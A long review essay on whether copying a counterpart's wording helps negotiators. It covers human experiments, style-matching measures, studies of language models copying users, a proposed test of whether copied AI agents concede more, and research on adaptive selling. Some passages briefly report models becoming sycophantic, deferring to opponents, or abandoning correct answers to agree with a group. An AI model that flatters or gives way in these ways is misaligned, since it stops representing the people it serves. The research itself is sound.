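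In another theory, the interactive alignment model, copying is automatic. Speakers pick up each other's words and sentence structures whether or not they like each other, which helps them understand the task in the same way. If this is right, copying could improve a negotiation without creating trust.

Maddux, Mullen and Galinsky (2007), in *Chameleons bake bigger pies and take bigger pieces*, proposed that negotiators feel at ease with a counterpart who copies them, trust that person, and so reveal more about what they want. The copier can then use this information to find terms that suit both sides or to get more for themselves.

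Most of the experiments use an exercise called New Recruit, which shows why disclosure matters. A job candidate and a recruiter negotiate eight terms of employment, each worth points to them. They want opposite things on two terms and the same thing on two others. The remaining four each matter more to one side than the other. For example, raising the bonus from 2 to 8 per cent gives the candidate 3,000 points and takes only 1,200 from the recruiter. The recruiter should agree in return for a concession on vacation time, which matters more to the recruiter. But neither side can see the other's points, so they have to discover such trades by talking.

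Disclosure can also weaken a negotiator's position. If the candidate reveals a preference for the location the recruiter also wants, the recruiter can present it as a concession and ask for something in return. Copied phrases have no bearing on the merits of a deal, so a copier who uses them to win concessions is manipulating the other side, even if both sides end up better off than they would have been without a deal.

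### Measured similarity and instructed copying

Language style matching measures how similar two speakers are in their use of function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, which hold a sentence together. Gonzales, Hancock and Pennebaker (2010), in *Language Style Matching as a Predictor of Social Dynamics in Small Groups*, introduced an algorithm for it and applied it to discussions in 70 groups. In the version that later negotiation studies use, the score for one category of words is

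LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b + 0.0001)

where a and b are the percentages of each speaker's words that fall into the category. The 0.0001 prevents division by zero when neither speaker uses such words. The overall score is the average over nine categories. An invented example with three of them shows the arithmetic:

| Category | Buyer | Seller | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | 12% | 8% | 1 − 4/20 = 0.80 |
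| Articles | 5% | 5% | 1 − 0/10 = 1.00 |
| Negations | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1 − 1/2 = 0.50 |

The average here is 0.77. Rare categories count as much as common ones, so using "not" a few more times can change the score noticeably.

Two people who talk alike from the start will score high without adjusting at all, so a high score does not prove that anyone accommodated. If one of them did adjust, the score does not show which one. When Richardson, McCulloch and colleagues (2019) paired speakers at random in *The Cooperation Link*, the average score was still between 0.82 and 0.85. The formula also ignores content words, so it misses copying such as a recruiter picking up the candidate's word "exciting".

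Similar language may also result from how a negotiation is going rather than influence it. Experimenters can test whether copying affects the outcome by telling randomly chosen negotiators to copy, but that instruction may also make them read the other side's messages more closely, which could help by itself. In the experiments that follow, the control groups were advised to keep their own plans in mind, so the comparison may partly reflect a difference in attention.

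### Copying gestures

Maddux and colleagues had 52 pairs of MBA students do the New Recruit negotiation exercise face to face. In 16 pairs, the researchers told the recruiter to copy the candidate's mannerisms, such as leaning back or rubbing the face, without being noticed. In 18 pairs they told the candidate to copy the recruiter, and in the other 18 they gave neither person this instruction. The students told to copy said they followed the instructions about a third of the time.

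Every pair reached a deal. Pairs with a copier earned a combined 12,512 points out of a possible 13,200, compared with 11,739 in the control group. Copying accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation not explained by other factors in the analysis (partial eta squared = 0.11).

Negotiators who copied also received most of the added points. Recruiters who copied averaged 6,431 points, compared with 5,611 for recruiters in the control group. Candidates who copied averaged 6,628, compared with 6,128 for candidates in the control group. Maddux and colleagues report that both differences were significant after adjusting for the other side's score, with partial eta squared values of 0.20 and 0.15.

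The published averages and standard deviations reproduce the result for recruiters, but not the one for candidates. The copying candidates' advantage over the control group is not significant when recalculated from those figures (p ≈ 0.22). The published test result matches a comparison between the control group and the candidates whom recruiters copied, so it seems to be for the wrong condition. The experiment is therefore better evidence that copying raises the total than that the copier reliably takes most of the increase.

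In their second experiment, pairs negotiated the sale of a gas station. The buyer could pay at most $500,000 and the seller needed at least $553,000, so no price alone could satisfy both. But the seller also needed a job after a trip, and the buyer needed someone to manage the station, so a pair that discovered this could agree on a lower price and a job for the seller. Copying made a deal more likely, and the copied side's trust statistically explained the effect. This exercise tests the role of disclosure more directly than New Recruit does, because pairs could not reach a deal without discovering an interest other than price.

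### Copying words in online chat

*Early words that work* (Swaab, Maddux and Sinaceur, 2011) tested whether copying also works in text, and whether its timing matters. The first experiment used New Recruit with 66 MBA students in Thailand, or 11 pairs in each of three groups. The pairs had an hour to negotiate. Some recruiters were told to copy the candidate's emoticons, jargon, metaphors and abbreviations during the first ten minutes, and others during the last ten. The second experiment used 48 American and Dutch executives, 12 pairs per group, and had no control group.

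| Experiment and condition | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, early copying | 6,182 | 4,982 | 11,164 |
| 1, late copying | 4,345 | 5,309 | 9,655 |
| 1, no instruction to copy | 4,691 | 5,291 | 9,982 |
| 2, early copying | 6,183 | 4,867 | 11,050 |
| 2, late copying | 4,758 | 6,542 | 11,300 |

The candidates' points in the first experiment are calculated by subtracting the recruiters' average from the total.

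In the first experiment, early copiers clearly outscored late copiers (p = .012), but their advantage over the control group was borderline (p = .056). The differences are large, at about 1.1 and 0.8 standard deviations (calculated). But with only 11 pairs per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 1.25 standard deviations or more, and significant results from such small groups tend to overstate the true effect.

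It is also unclear how much the recruiters' behavior differed. Early copiers said they copied 35 per cent of the time in the first ten minutes, but late copiers, who were not supposed to copy then, reported 28 per cent. Swaab and colleagues could not check these reports against the chats because most transcripts had no timestamps.

The second experiment had usable transcripts for all but three pairs. Coders counted how often a recruiter repeated or slightly altered the candidate's words, such as answering "Is this a good time to talk?" with "This is a great time to talk." Early copiers did this about three times in the first ten minutes, compared with once for late copiers. A gap of 1,425 points is large for a difference of two repetitions, but the coders may have missed subtler copying.

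Candidates whose recruiter copied early scored 1,675 points less than those whose recruiter copied late (p = .026). The pairs' combined scores were almost the same, so the timing mainly affected how the points were divided. This experiment had no control group, so early copying could have hurt the candidates, or late copying could have helped them. In the first experiment, which had a control group, copying did not significantly change the candidates' scores.

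Late copying may have helped candidates because recruiters who copied late repeated more words of agreement, such as "ok" and "agree". The recruiters who repeated these words most tended to earn less. Swaab and colleagues suggest that repeating them late in a negotiation made it harder for recruiters to protect their interests. But a recruiter who is giving in will also write "ok" more often, so the repetition may be a result of the concessions.

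Early copiers repeated more positive words, such as "great" and "exciting". Their candidates also trusted them more, at 5.83 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.40. When Swaab and colleagues included trust in the analysis, the remaining effect of timing on the recruiter's score was no longer significant. This fits the proposed chain, but they did not vary trust independently, so a recruiter who seemed warm and attentive could have gained both more trust and more points without trust causing the better score. They also did not measure how much the candidates disclosed, so disclosure's role in the chain remains untested here.

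### Copying questions

*When Asking “What” and “How” Helps You Win*, by Muir, Joinson and colleagues, is the closest to an independent replication among the studies discussed here. In it, 84 students negotiated New Recruit in pairs by instant messaging for 30 minutes. In a third of the pairs both students were told to copy, in another third only one was, and in the rest neither was.

| Who had instructions to copy | Pairs' total points | Matching in style | Matching in question words |
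|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6,909 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| One | 9,050 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Both | 10,800 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The reported effect on total points was large (partial eta squared = 0.24). Individually, copiers averaged 5,040 points and non-copiers 3,628 (p = .05, partial eta squared = 0.08). The non-copiers include people from pairs in which nobody copied, so this comparison does not show that copiers did better than the people they copied.

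Muir and colleagues also excluded from these scores the ten pairs that did not agree on all eight terms. Six came from the 14 pairs in which both students copied, and two came from each of the other groups. The difference between groups could be due to chance (p = .12), but excluding those pairs may make mutual copying look better than it was. The published counts are also inconsistent, since removing six pairs from the 14 in which both students copied should leave eight, but the paper lists ten in that group.

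Trust did not explain the effect. People whose partner copied them reported more rapport than people in pairs without copying (16.8 compared with 12.3, out of 21), but did not differ significantly in trust or liking. Their average trust was still higher, at 4.00 compared with 2.91 on a five-point scale. Muir and colleagues measured trust with a single question, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

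The increase in matching of question words, such as "how", "what" and "why", did statistically account for the higher totals. This suggests that copying improves deals simply by leading negotiators to ask useful questions. A negotiator who answers "What matters most to you?" with a similar question asks for the information that the pair needs. The question matters more than the copied wording, and would help even if the copying created no trust.

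This finding needs replication, as Muir and colleagues say. They measured matching in dozens of word categories and found that instructions to copy raised it in seven, counting the overall style score. Of these, only matching in question words and words of agreement also predicted higher point totals; overall style matching did not. Only question words passed the final test, and with so many categories, one could pass by chance.

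### When similar language goes with failure

Ireland and Henderson (2014), in *Language Style Matching, Engagement, and Impasse in Negotiations*, found that pairs with more similar language were more likely to end without a deal. These pairs were also more socially engaged but less focused on the task. The 64 pairs in the study had 20 minutes to settle four issues by instant messaging. Each person was concerned only with their own gain, and nobody was told to copy their counterpart's language.

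A negotiator can match the other side's language without making concessions. In a sample exchange in Discover's *Choose Your Words Wisely to Win a Negotiation*, a popular account of the study, Sophie matches Boris's polite style, including adverbs such as "just" and "really", but is unwilling to yield. Matching may therefore show how much attention two people are paying to each other, whether they are getting along or arguing.

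Richardson and colleagues found that matching could be associated with either more or less success. In their main negotiation experiment, 80 pairs discussed eight terms of employment face to face. Half the pairs tried to earn as many points as possible together, while in the other half each person tried to beat the other. In half of each group, the employer had more power because they could see the employee's points for four of the eight terms. Success meant agreeing on all eight terms within 30 minutes.

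| Type of negotiation | Average matching, pairs that agreed | Average matching, pairs that failed | Pairs that failed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, equal power | 0.86 | 0.84 | 7 |
| Cooperative, unequal power | 0.86 | 0.91 | 7 |
| Competitive, equal power | 0.83 | 0.92 | 8 |
| Competitive, unequal power | 0.89 | 0.71 | 3 |

In competitive negotiations, language matching was associated with failure when the negotiators had equal power and with success when they had unequal power. The combined effect of power, type of negotiation and outcome was large (eta squared = 0.43), but the lowest average matching score, 0.71, comes from only three pairs.

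Richardson and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's expectations about who will copy them and when. On this account, people expect matching between equals who cooperate, but matching interferes when equals compete because it signals friendliness. The researchers acknowledge other explanations, including that matching reflects a cooperative personality or helps people do the task.

Their other experiments give limited support. In a cooperative map-reading task, unequal pairs matched each other's language more when they failed than when they succeeded, but only two unequal pairs succeeded. The researchers report that in a shorter negotiation, unequal pairs again matched more when they reached a deal. The published averages suggest the reverse. Unequal pairs averaged 0.79 for matching overall and those that failed averaged 0.86, so those that succeeded must have averaged below 0.79.

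Studies of police work also link matching to success when power is unequal. *Language style matching and police interrogation outcomes* (2014) found that suspects matched the interrogator's style more in interrogations that ended in a confession. A confession is a success for the police but usually a loss for the suspect. Here the person who adjusted their language gave way, whereas in the experiments with instructed copying the copier tended to gain. Following someone's lead and copying them deliberately may look similar in a transcript but have different causes.

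### How far the findings fit together

The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Ireland and Henderson counted whether pairs reached a deal, while Maddux and colleagues counted points in an exercise where every pair reached one. Copying could improve the terms of completed deals and still make pairs less likely to finish on time. The experiment by Muir and colleagues may show both effects, since mutual copiers earned the most points when they finished but also had the most partial deals.

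Timing may explain some of the rest. Ireland and Henderson found that matching early in a negotiation, but not late, predicted a more positive conversation. Swaab's experiments also found an advantage for early copying. A friendly start can make people more willing to share information, while attention to the relationship near a deadline may distract them from the terms.

The findings on power are harder to reconcile. The recruiters and candidates in New Recruit had equal access to information and each tried to maximize their own points. Instructed copying seemed to help them, yet Richardson and colleagues found that matching was associated with failure in a similar competitive, equal-power setting. The results may differ because the instructions encouraged people to repeat particular phrases and ask questions, while Richardson and colleagues measured similarity in function words. None of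 these experiments varied both power and instructed copying, so they cannot show whether copying would help the weaker side, the stronger side or neither.

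## Do language models copy, and does being copied move them?

In several of the human experiments, negotiators who copied their counterpart's wording got better deals. A seller hoping to use this tactic on a buyer's agent would need to know whether a language model concedes more when a counterpart copies it. Researchers have mostly studied the easier questions of whether models copy the people who write to them and how people react when they do. Those findings do not show how a model will bargain when it is copied, because a model could copy everyone it talks to and still be unaffected by being copied.

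### How much models copy their users

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured copying in WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Because language style matching cannot show which speaker adjusted, Blevins used a measure from *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (2011), a study of film dialogue, that scores each speaker separately:

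convergence = P(reply has the feature, given that the message before it has it) − P(reply has the feature)

P stands for probability, and a feature can be a type of function word or a particular noun. Suppose 40 of a user's 100 messages contain a negation such as "not". If half of all the model's replies contain a negation, and 28 of its replies to those 40 messages (70%) do, its convergence is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. A negative score means that the speaker uses a feature less often than usual when the other has just used it.

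| Speaker (English conversations) | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, replying to users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users, replying to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday conversations | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People in technical-support chats | 0.020–0.022 | 0.103–0.104 |

ChatGPT copied function words about twice as much as its users did, and nouns more than three times as much. Users copied ChatGPT roughly as much as people copy each other. ChatGPT also copied more than its users did in the other seven languages that Blevins examined, including Spanish and Chinese. The amount it copied did not consistently rise or fall as conversations went on.

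The noun scores probably overstate copying of style, because it is hard to answer a question about a contract without using the word "contract". Blevins reduced this problem by choosing nouns with synonyms where possible, but people still ask ChatGPT more questions than it asks them.

The models in these conversations, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also several generations old. Blevins notes that Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, a somewhat later model.

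Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested sixteen models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. From the sixth turn on, each model took over one speaker's part in everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. The researchers compared each reply with the original speaker's and with a random line from the same collection. In 44 of the 48 pairings of model and collection, the model matched the previous message's function words better than random lines did. In 38, it reused more of the message's words than the original speaker had.

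Models trained to follow instructions generally copied less than versions trained only to predict text. This suggests that copying comes from predicting words that fit the conversation so far, not from training in politeness. Commercial agents are trained to follow instructions, so they may copy less than the average model in this experiment. But ChatGPT is also trained this way, and it still copied more than its users did. The two studies used different measures, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

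No comparable scores seem to exist for models released in 2026. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), a related experiment, had agents describe abstract shapes to each other. Pairs of people who play this game gradually settle on their own names for the shapes. The agents succeeded at the task and shared many words, but mainly because they had learned similar vocabulary in training and wrote long descriptions. Two negotiating agents may likewise sound alike from their first messages without either copying the other.

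### How people react to a chatbot that copies them

*Towards Stable and Personalised Profiles for Lexical Alignment in Spoken Human-Agent Dialogue* (2025) cites several studies in which people judged an agent more favorably when it adopted their words. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, found the opposite with a chatbot that adjusted its style automatically.

In one experiment, 162 American adults chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1-nano. For about half of them, the chatbot had one fixed instruction, to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the others, software analyzed the function words in the user's last five messages before each reply and wrote a new style instruction, for example to adopt a casual and social tone. Users did not know which version they had.

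Users rated the fixed chatbot higher than the adaptive one on whether it adapted to the way they talked (4.14 versus 3.74 out of 5, p = .003). They were also more satisfied with the fixed version (p = .009) and found it more personal (p = .046), while the difference in trust fell just short of significance (p = .056). Satisfaction, personalness and trust were among seven outcomes that Brandt and Wang measured, and none of the seven differences would be significant after a strict correction for seven tests (arithmetic).

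Brandt and Wang suggest that the changes in tone made the adaptive chatbot seem incoherent, although they did not test this separately. The experiment is weaker evidence about copying itself, because average style matching did not differ between the two versions. The adaptive chatbot only prevented the gradual decline in matching that occurred with the fixed one. If GPT-4.1-nano copies by default, as older ChatGPT models did, both groups were talking to a chatbot that copied them, and one group's chatbot was also given shifting instructions.

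*Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (Brandt, 2025) examines ways for a chatbot to copy users without such abrupt changes. Brandt replayed the 162 conversations in a simulation and described the style of each message by eight features, including formality, sentiment and sentence length. He scored the chatbot's replies for synchrony (similarity to the user's style) and stability (similarity to the chatbot's previous reply). A chatbot that copied without limit had a stability of 0.542, on a scale where 1 means an identical style. Capping each change and blending it with the chatbot's earlier style raised stability to 0.878 but reduced synchrony by 17 per cent. The reduction was larger in three public collections of dialogues. Nobody rated the simulated replies, so we don't yet know whether people would prefer them.

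These chatbots were not selling anything. A person who finds a chatbot pleasant may still refuse to pay it more, and may become suspicious when a seller is friendly.

### Whether a copied model concedes more

No published experiment appears to have tested this directly in bargaining. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) refers to "prior work on AI linguistic mimicry", but the studies it cites are experiments on people by Maddux, Swaab and their colleagues. In its own data, from about 120,000 negotiations between GPT-4o-mini agents, agents with warmer instructions closed more deals but obtained less in them. This result does not test copying, because an agent can be warm without copying its counterpart, or copy a hostile one.

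Copying a language model's wording could influence it even if it feels nothing. A model generates text to fit the conversation so far, and a conversation in which both sides write alike may resemble the friendly exchanges in its training texts. Those texts include film scripts, whose characters echo each other's function words even though they are invented and cannot gain approval by doing so. A model could therefore have learned that similar wording and agreement go together, without having any equivalent of liking.

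Deference to users could have a similar effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models often become more sycophantic, or inclined to agree with and flatter the user, when given the context of earlier interactions. Negotiation software may pass the counterpart's messages to the agent the same way it passes a user's, so the agent might defer to its opponent. But such an agent may concede whether or not the opponent copies it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models tend to make conciliatory offers designed to win acceptance, while people place more weight on fairness.

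Models also reproduce some human responses to similarity. Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro gave agents different values and had them talk in pairs (*Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, 2025). Agents with similar values reported more trust in each other. Similar style might have the same effect, but an agent gives up nothing by reporting trust, whereas conceding on price costs its principal money.

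The strongest reason for doubt is that copying is supposed to build trust, which leads to disclosure and then to a better deal, but nobody has demonstrated this chain in models. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had agents negotiate repeatedly in groups where one member secretly tried to prevent agreement. Agents that kept track of trust could identify the saboteur within a few games. Trust raised agreement rates by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the researchers explicitly guided the agents to use it in their decisions.

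Models also have trouble using what a counterpart reveals. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what their counterpart valued. The agents understood this early and accurately but did not reliably get better deals, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Even if copying led a buyer's agent to reveal more, a seller's agent might not profit from it.

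A model may also show a human effect only because it recognizes the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) repeated Solomon Asch's classic conformity test, in which everyone else in a group gives the same wrong answer to a simple visual question. The models ignored the group when the prompt did not identify the experiment, but when it did, some stated the right answer and then overrode it to agree with the others. A model that recognizes a study of mimicry might similarly act out the textbook result but not respond that way in an ordinary negotiation.

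### How much wording can change a deal

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, give a rough idea of how large an effect being copied could have. They had nine models bargain over supply contracts, once with written messages and once with only numerical offers. The buyers' average share of the surplus barely changed, and five of the nine models showed no detectable shift. Removing the messages raised the share of GPT-5-mini's buyers from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent, but it shifted the surplus toward sellers for two Gemini models.

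Copying a few phrases probably won't move a model if removing every message makes no difference. But Liang and Xu removed both sides' messages, so the effects of a persuasive buyer and a persuasive seller may have cancelled out. Their prompts also gave agents the payoff formulas, which leaves less room for persuasion than there is in haggling over a used laptop.

Some models are clearly sensitive to the form of a negotiation. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) compared talks in English and Korean. Agreement rates between Qwen agents differed by about 14 percentage points, although the uncertainty interval reached zero, and average agreed prices were lower in Korean for both Qwen and Gemini. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) also found that outcomes varied with the language under the same rules and incentives. But switching languages is a far larger change than copying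 a phrase. TERMS-Bench offers a closer comparison, because all 13 models obtained lower surplus when the counterpart's wording carried clues about attitude, but those clues did not copy the agent's own style.

### Similar wording and similar prices

Convergence scores count words and ignore the size of the offers. An agent can copy every habit in its counterpart's writing without changing its price. In Ireland and Henderson's study, human pairs with more similar language were more likely to end without a deal.

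In simulated disputes too, models with nearly equal scores for language alignment differed widely in how often they reached a deal. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents argue as buyer and seller about a jersey bought online. They ran 250 disputes with each of four models and compared them with 248 between people. On a measure of how closely the two sides' language aligned, the human pairs averaged 0.311 and every model was within 0.014 of that. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never walked away, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 53 per cent of disputes.

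Prices can also move together without conversation. The GPT sellers in Lee's market followed their rivals' prices although they could not send messages. In Liang and Xu's experiment, buyers obtained on average 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen, and the order was the same without messages. The split therefore seems to depend largely on how models choose and judge numbers. Detecting whether agents match prices requires comparing the prices themselves, since two sellers' messages may sound alike only because they use the same model.

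### An experiment on copied offers

A direct test would send an agent the same offers in different styles and compare its share of the surplus. Suppose a buyer's agent writes, "hmm thats a bit high for me, any chance of 75?" and the seller's next price is 86. The seller's reply could take four forms:

| Version | Seller's message |
|---|---|
| Copied | "hmm thats a bit low for me, any chance of 86?" |
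| Neutral | "I can't accept 75. Would you pay 86?" |
| Contrasting | "Regrettably, 75 is insufficient. Might you consider 86?" |
| Casual, but copied from another buyer | "nah 75 wont work, could u do 86?" |

The neutral version can show whether copying helps the seller or a contrasting style hurts it. The fourth version is needed because an agent might concede more to anyone who writes casually. Copying itself matters only if the agent concedes more to its own phrases than to another buyer's.

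TERMS-Bench already has the basic mechanism, since its formulas set each offer before a language model words it. For this test, the seller should also follow a list of prices set in advance and accept any bid that meets the next price on it. Otherwise, a small difference in the agent's second reply could change every later offer. The list also fixes the opening price, and Cosentino and colleagues found that deals depend heavily on it.

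If the buyer's limit is 100 and the seller's is 60, each increase of 2 in the price lowers the buyer's share of the surplus by 0.05. The analysis should count failed negotiations as a share of zero, because otherwise a style that drives away difficult buyers could appear to produce better deals.

The versions should match in length, politeness and number of questions, since questions may explain some of the benefit of copying among people. The researchers should also calculate convergence scores to confirm that the copied messages are closer to the agent's style, because the messages from Brandt and Wang's adaptive chatbot were not, on average, closer to its partner's style. A different model from the agent's should write the neutral messages, or they may resemble the agent's by default. The prompt should not mention mimicry or use a well-known exercise such as New Recruit, since either could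 produce a textbook response. The test should cover several models, as both buyers and sellers, because Liang and Xu found that the side the messages favored depended on the model.

Large samples would be affordable, unlike in the human studies. Assuming surplus shares have a standard deviation of 0.20, about 250 negotiations per version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, and about 1,570 per version would give the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 (both sample sizes are calculated).

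## Adapting the sales pitch to the buyer

Salespeople fit a pitch to the buyer by copying the buyer's words and by changing which product they show, which arguments they use and how hard they push. Weitz, Sujan and Sujan (1986) named this practice adaptive selling. They defined it as any change in sales behavior "during a customer interaction or across customer interactions" that responds to what the seller perceives about the situation (quoted in Dion, *Adaptive Selling, Buyer-Seller Similarity and Intermediate Salesgoals*).

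### One cue, two uses

In adaptive selling, the seller reads cues from the buyer, places the buyer in a category and chooses a tactic to suit it. The seller then watches the response, adjusts and repeats the process.

Suppose a shop sells a laptop that costs it 600. Half of its customers are business buyers who would pay up to 780, and the other half are private buyers who would pay up to 700. If the shop cannot tell them apart, it does best to charge everyone 700, which earns it 100 per customer. At 780, only the business buyers would buy, and the shop would earn an average of 90 per customer.

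A salesperson then notices that 80 per cent of business buyers ask about next-day repairs, but only 20 per cent of private buyers do. A customer who asks is therefore a business buyer with a probability of 0.8. Quoting that customer 780 earns an average profit of 0.8 × 180 = 144, compared with a certain 100 from quoting 700. The shop still quotes everyone else 700, and its average profit rises to 122.

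Buyers lose more than the shop gains. Business buyers used to keep 80 each, but now only the fifth of them who don't mention repairs do, so buyers lose an average of 32 per customer across the whole shop. The difference of 10 comes from private buyers who ask about repairs, hear 780 and leave. The salesperson can recover these sales in the last steps of the loop by treating a refusal as a sign that the buyer was put in the wrong category and dropping the price to 700, which raises the average profit to 132. This works only as long as business buyers don't learn to refuse the first price too.

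The salesperson could also use the same cue to help the customer, by responding to the question with a laptop and a repair contract that is worth more to the customer than it adds to the price. Adaptation tends to serve buyers when the seller fits the product or information to their needs, but it extracts more from them when the seller fits the price or pressure to their limit. Charging 780 is not manipulation, because the buyer can judge the price on its merits, but it costs business buyers most of the gain they would otherwise have kept.

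### What adapting does for the seller

Spiro and Weitz (1990) published a questionnaire that measures how much salespeople adapt. According to Dion, who used an earlier version, they thought adapting consisted partly of self-monitoring (adjusting one's own behavior to the situation), empathy and social self-confidence.

The largest body of evidence comes from a meta-analysis of 155 samples with more than 31,000 salespeople (Franke and Park, 2006). Salespeople who adapted more to their customers performed better according to their own ratings, their managers' ratings and objective measures, after controlling for gender and selling experience. Customer orientation, which means trying to help customers buy what suits them, was linked to higher self-ratings but not to better results on the other two measures.

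The average correlations across all the traits and outcomes that Franke and Park examined were modest, ranging from −0.16 to 0.35, and a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since successful salespeople may have more freedom to vary their approach. *Charting the Course for Adaptive Selling*, a new review and meta-analysis by Vinoy, Shankar and Rohit (2025), recommends longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time and could show whether salespeople start adapting before their results improve.

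Dion collected reports from both sides of 36 trading relationships between salespeople and professional purchasers in the American Midwest. The purchasers rated each salesperson's performance, including the service they received and the share of their purchases that went to the salesperson's firm. Adaptive selling had a weak direct link to performance. Its coefficients ranged from 0.04 to 0.22, depending on the other variable in the analysis, and none was significant. The purchaser's trust in the salesperson (0.73) and liking for them (0.67) were much more strongly linked to performance.

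This does not contradict the meta-analysis. With 36 pairs, a study can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.45 or more (calculated), larger than any average Franke and Park report. Dion also asked purchasers to recruit salespeople they had dealt with for at least a year, which excluded anyone whose pitch had failed. The strong links with trust and liking may be inflated, because the same purchaser rated everything and general goodwill could have raised every score. Dion also found that salespeople whose weight was similar to the purchaser's performed better, while similarity in height made no significant difference, which suggests how much chance can affect results in such a small sample.

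Neither study measured whether buyers got good deals. Dion's ratings come closest to measuring this, but a satisfied customer may still have overpaid. For example, the business buyer who pays 780 for the laptop can't know that the next customer pays 700.

### Clerks who repeat what customers say

Field experiments have tested copying on shop customers. *The chameleon effect in customer relationship management* (Kulesza, Dolinski and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a beauty shop, where customers spent an average of 101 zloty when the saleswoman copied them and 41 zloty when she did not. In another, Jacob and colleagues (2011) had clerks in an electronics shop repeat customers' requests. A customer who asked, "Can you help me buy an MP3 player?" heard the whole request repeated in the answer, while customers in the control group heard only something like "of course". Customers whom the clerks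 copied tended to spend more, especially on products the clerk recommended.

Kulesza and colleagues then tested whether the goodwill extends to the business. In a large grocery shop, 46 customers brought complaints to the service desk. The employee either repeated each customer's words and sentence structure or confirmed briefly with "yes", "clear" or "done". Customers rated the encounter out of 7.

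| Rating | Employee copied | Employee confirmed briefly |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's kindness | 6.48 | 5.61 |
| Employee's work | 6.35 | 5.61 |
| Opinion of the shop | 6.04 | 5.09 |
| Willingness to return | 6.35 | 5.57 |

Their main experiment, in a chain hotel, also found better ratings for both the employee and the business.

These designs may overstate the effect of copying, because an employee who repeats a complaint shows that she has understood it, while one who says "clear" may not have listened. A third group, in which the employee confirmed the details in her own words, would separate the effect of copying from that of attention. If attention explains the ratings, customers were responding to better service.

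Two experiments with drinks are harder to explain that way. Kulesza and colleagues summarize one in which participants judged the taste of an unpleasant sports drink more favorably when the interviewer copied them. Copying doesn't change the drink, so this fits the definition of manipulation. Tanner and colleagues (2008) found that copying improved people's opinion of a sports drink even when they knew the interviewer had a personal interest in the research. Telling buyers about a seller's motives may therefore not protect them.

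### Freelancers and the buyer's brief

In *Communication in the Gig Economy*, Urwin and Ludwig (2021) studied copying in text on a far larger scale. On the freelance platform they examined, a buyer posts a short job with a proposed payment, freelancers submit sealed bids, and the buyer picks one. The main analysis covered 2.3 million bids by 34,851 freelancers.

Urwin and Ludwig scored each brief and each bid by the share of its words in each of four groups. They used words for services, such as "developer", to measure task information, and words such as "I" and "me" to measure personal information. The other two groups were concrete words and emotional words. A bid could therefore match a brief without repeating any of its phrases.

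Freelancers won jobs more often, and at higher prices relative to the buyer's original offer, when their use of task information and emotional words matched the buyer's. They were less successful when they matched a buyer who gave little personal information or wrote vaguely. Urwin and Ludwig advise freelancers always to give more personal information and write more concretely than the buyer.

In their example, a buyer asks for "someone for an SEO job", meaning work to raise a website's search ranking. One freelancer claims "plenty of experience", which is as vague as the brief. Another mentions four years of writing search-friendly articles and suggests pieces about the everyday lives of pets, the subject of the buyer's website. The second reply gives the buyer something to check and a better idea of what the money will buy.

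Better freelancers may also write better bids, which would produce some of this pattern even if wording had no effect. Urwin and Ludwig used statistical models to correct for such differences. They also ran four small experiments. More of each feature reduced people's uncertainty about a bid and affected whether they would hire the freelancer. But the experiments tested the effect of how much of a feature a bid contained, not the effect of matching the brief.

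It is unclear whether buyers benefited overall. A higher price may be fair payment for a lower risk of hiring the wrong person, or buyers may have paid more because the writing was persuasive. For freelancers, the study measured whether they won the job and at what price, which does not show whether the buyers who paid more received better work.

### Warm and tough styles

A seller also has to decide how friendly to be. In a 2019 study of haggling over price, Jeong, Minson and colleagues held the first offers constant and found that negotiators with a tough style did better than those with a warm one. Without that control, tough negotiators might have done better simply by asking for more.

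Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, compare this result with an experiment by Kopelman, Rosette and Thompson, in which deliberate displays of positive emotion made deals and concessions more likely, and suggest that the best style depends on the situation. Barry and Friedman found that agreeable and outgoing people did worse when haggling over a single price, but not when the two sides could trade one issue for another. This may help explain why copying worked in New Recruit, where negotiators gain by learning what the other side values. Sinaceur and Tiedens found that anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives, so a shopper who can easily go elsewhere has less reason to give in to it.

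Language-model agents showed a similar trade-off in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues. The 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, each wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent then negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. Another model scored the warmth of each set of instructions from 0 to 100.

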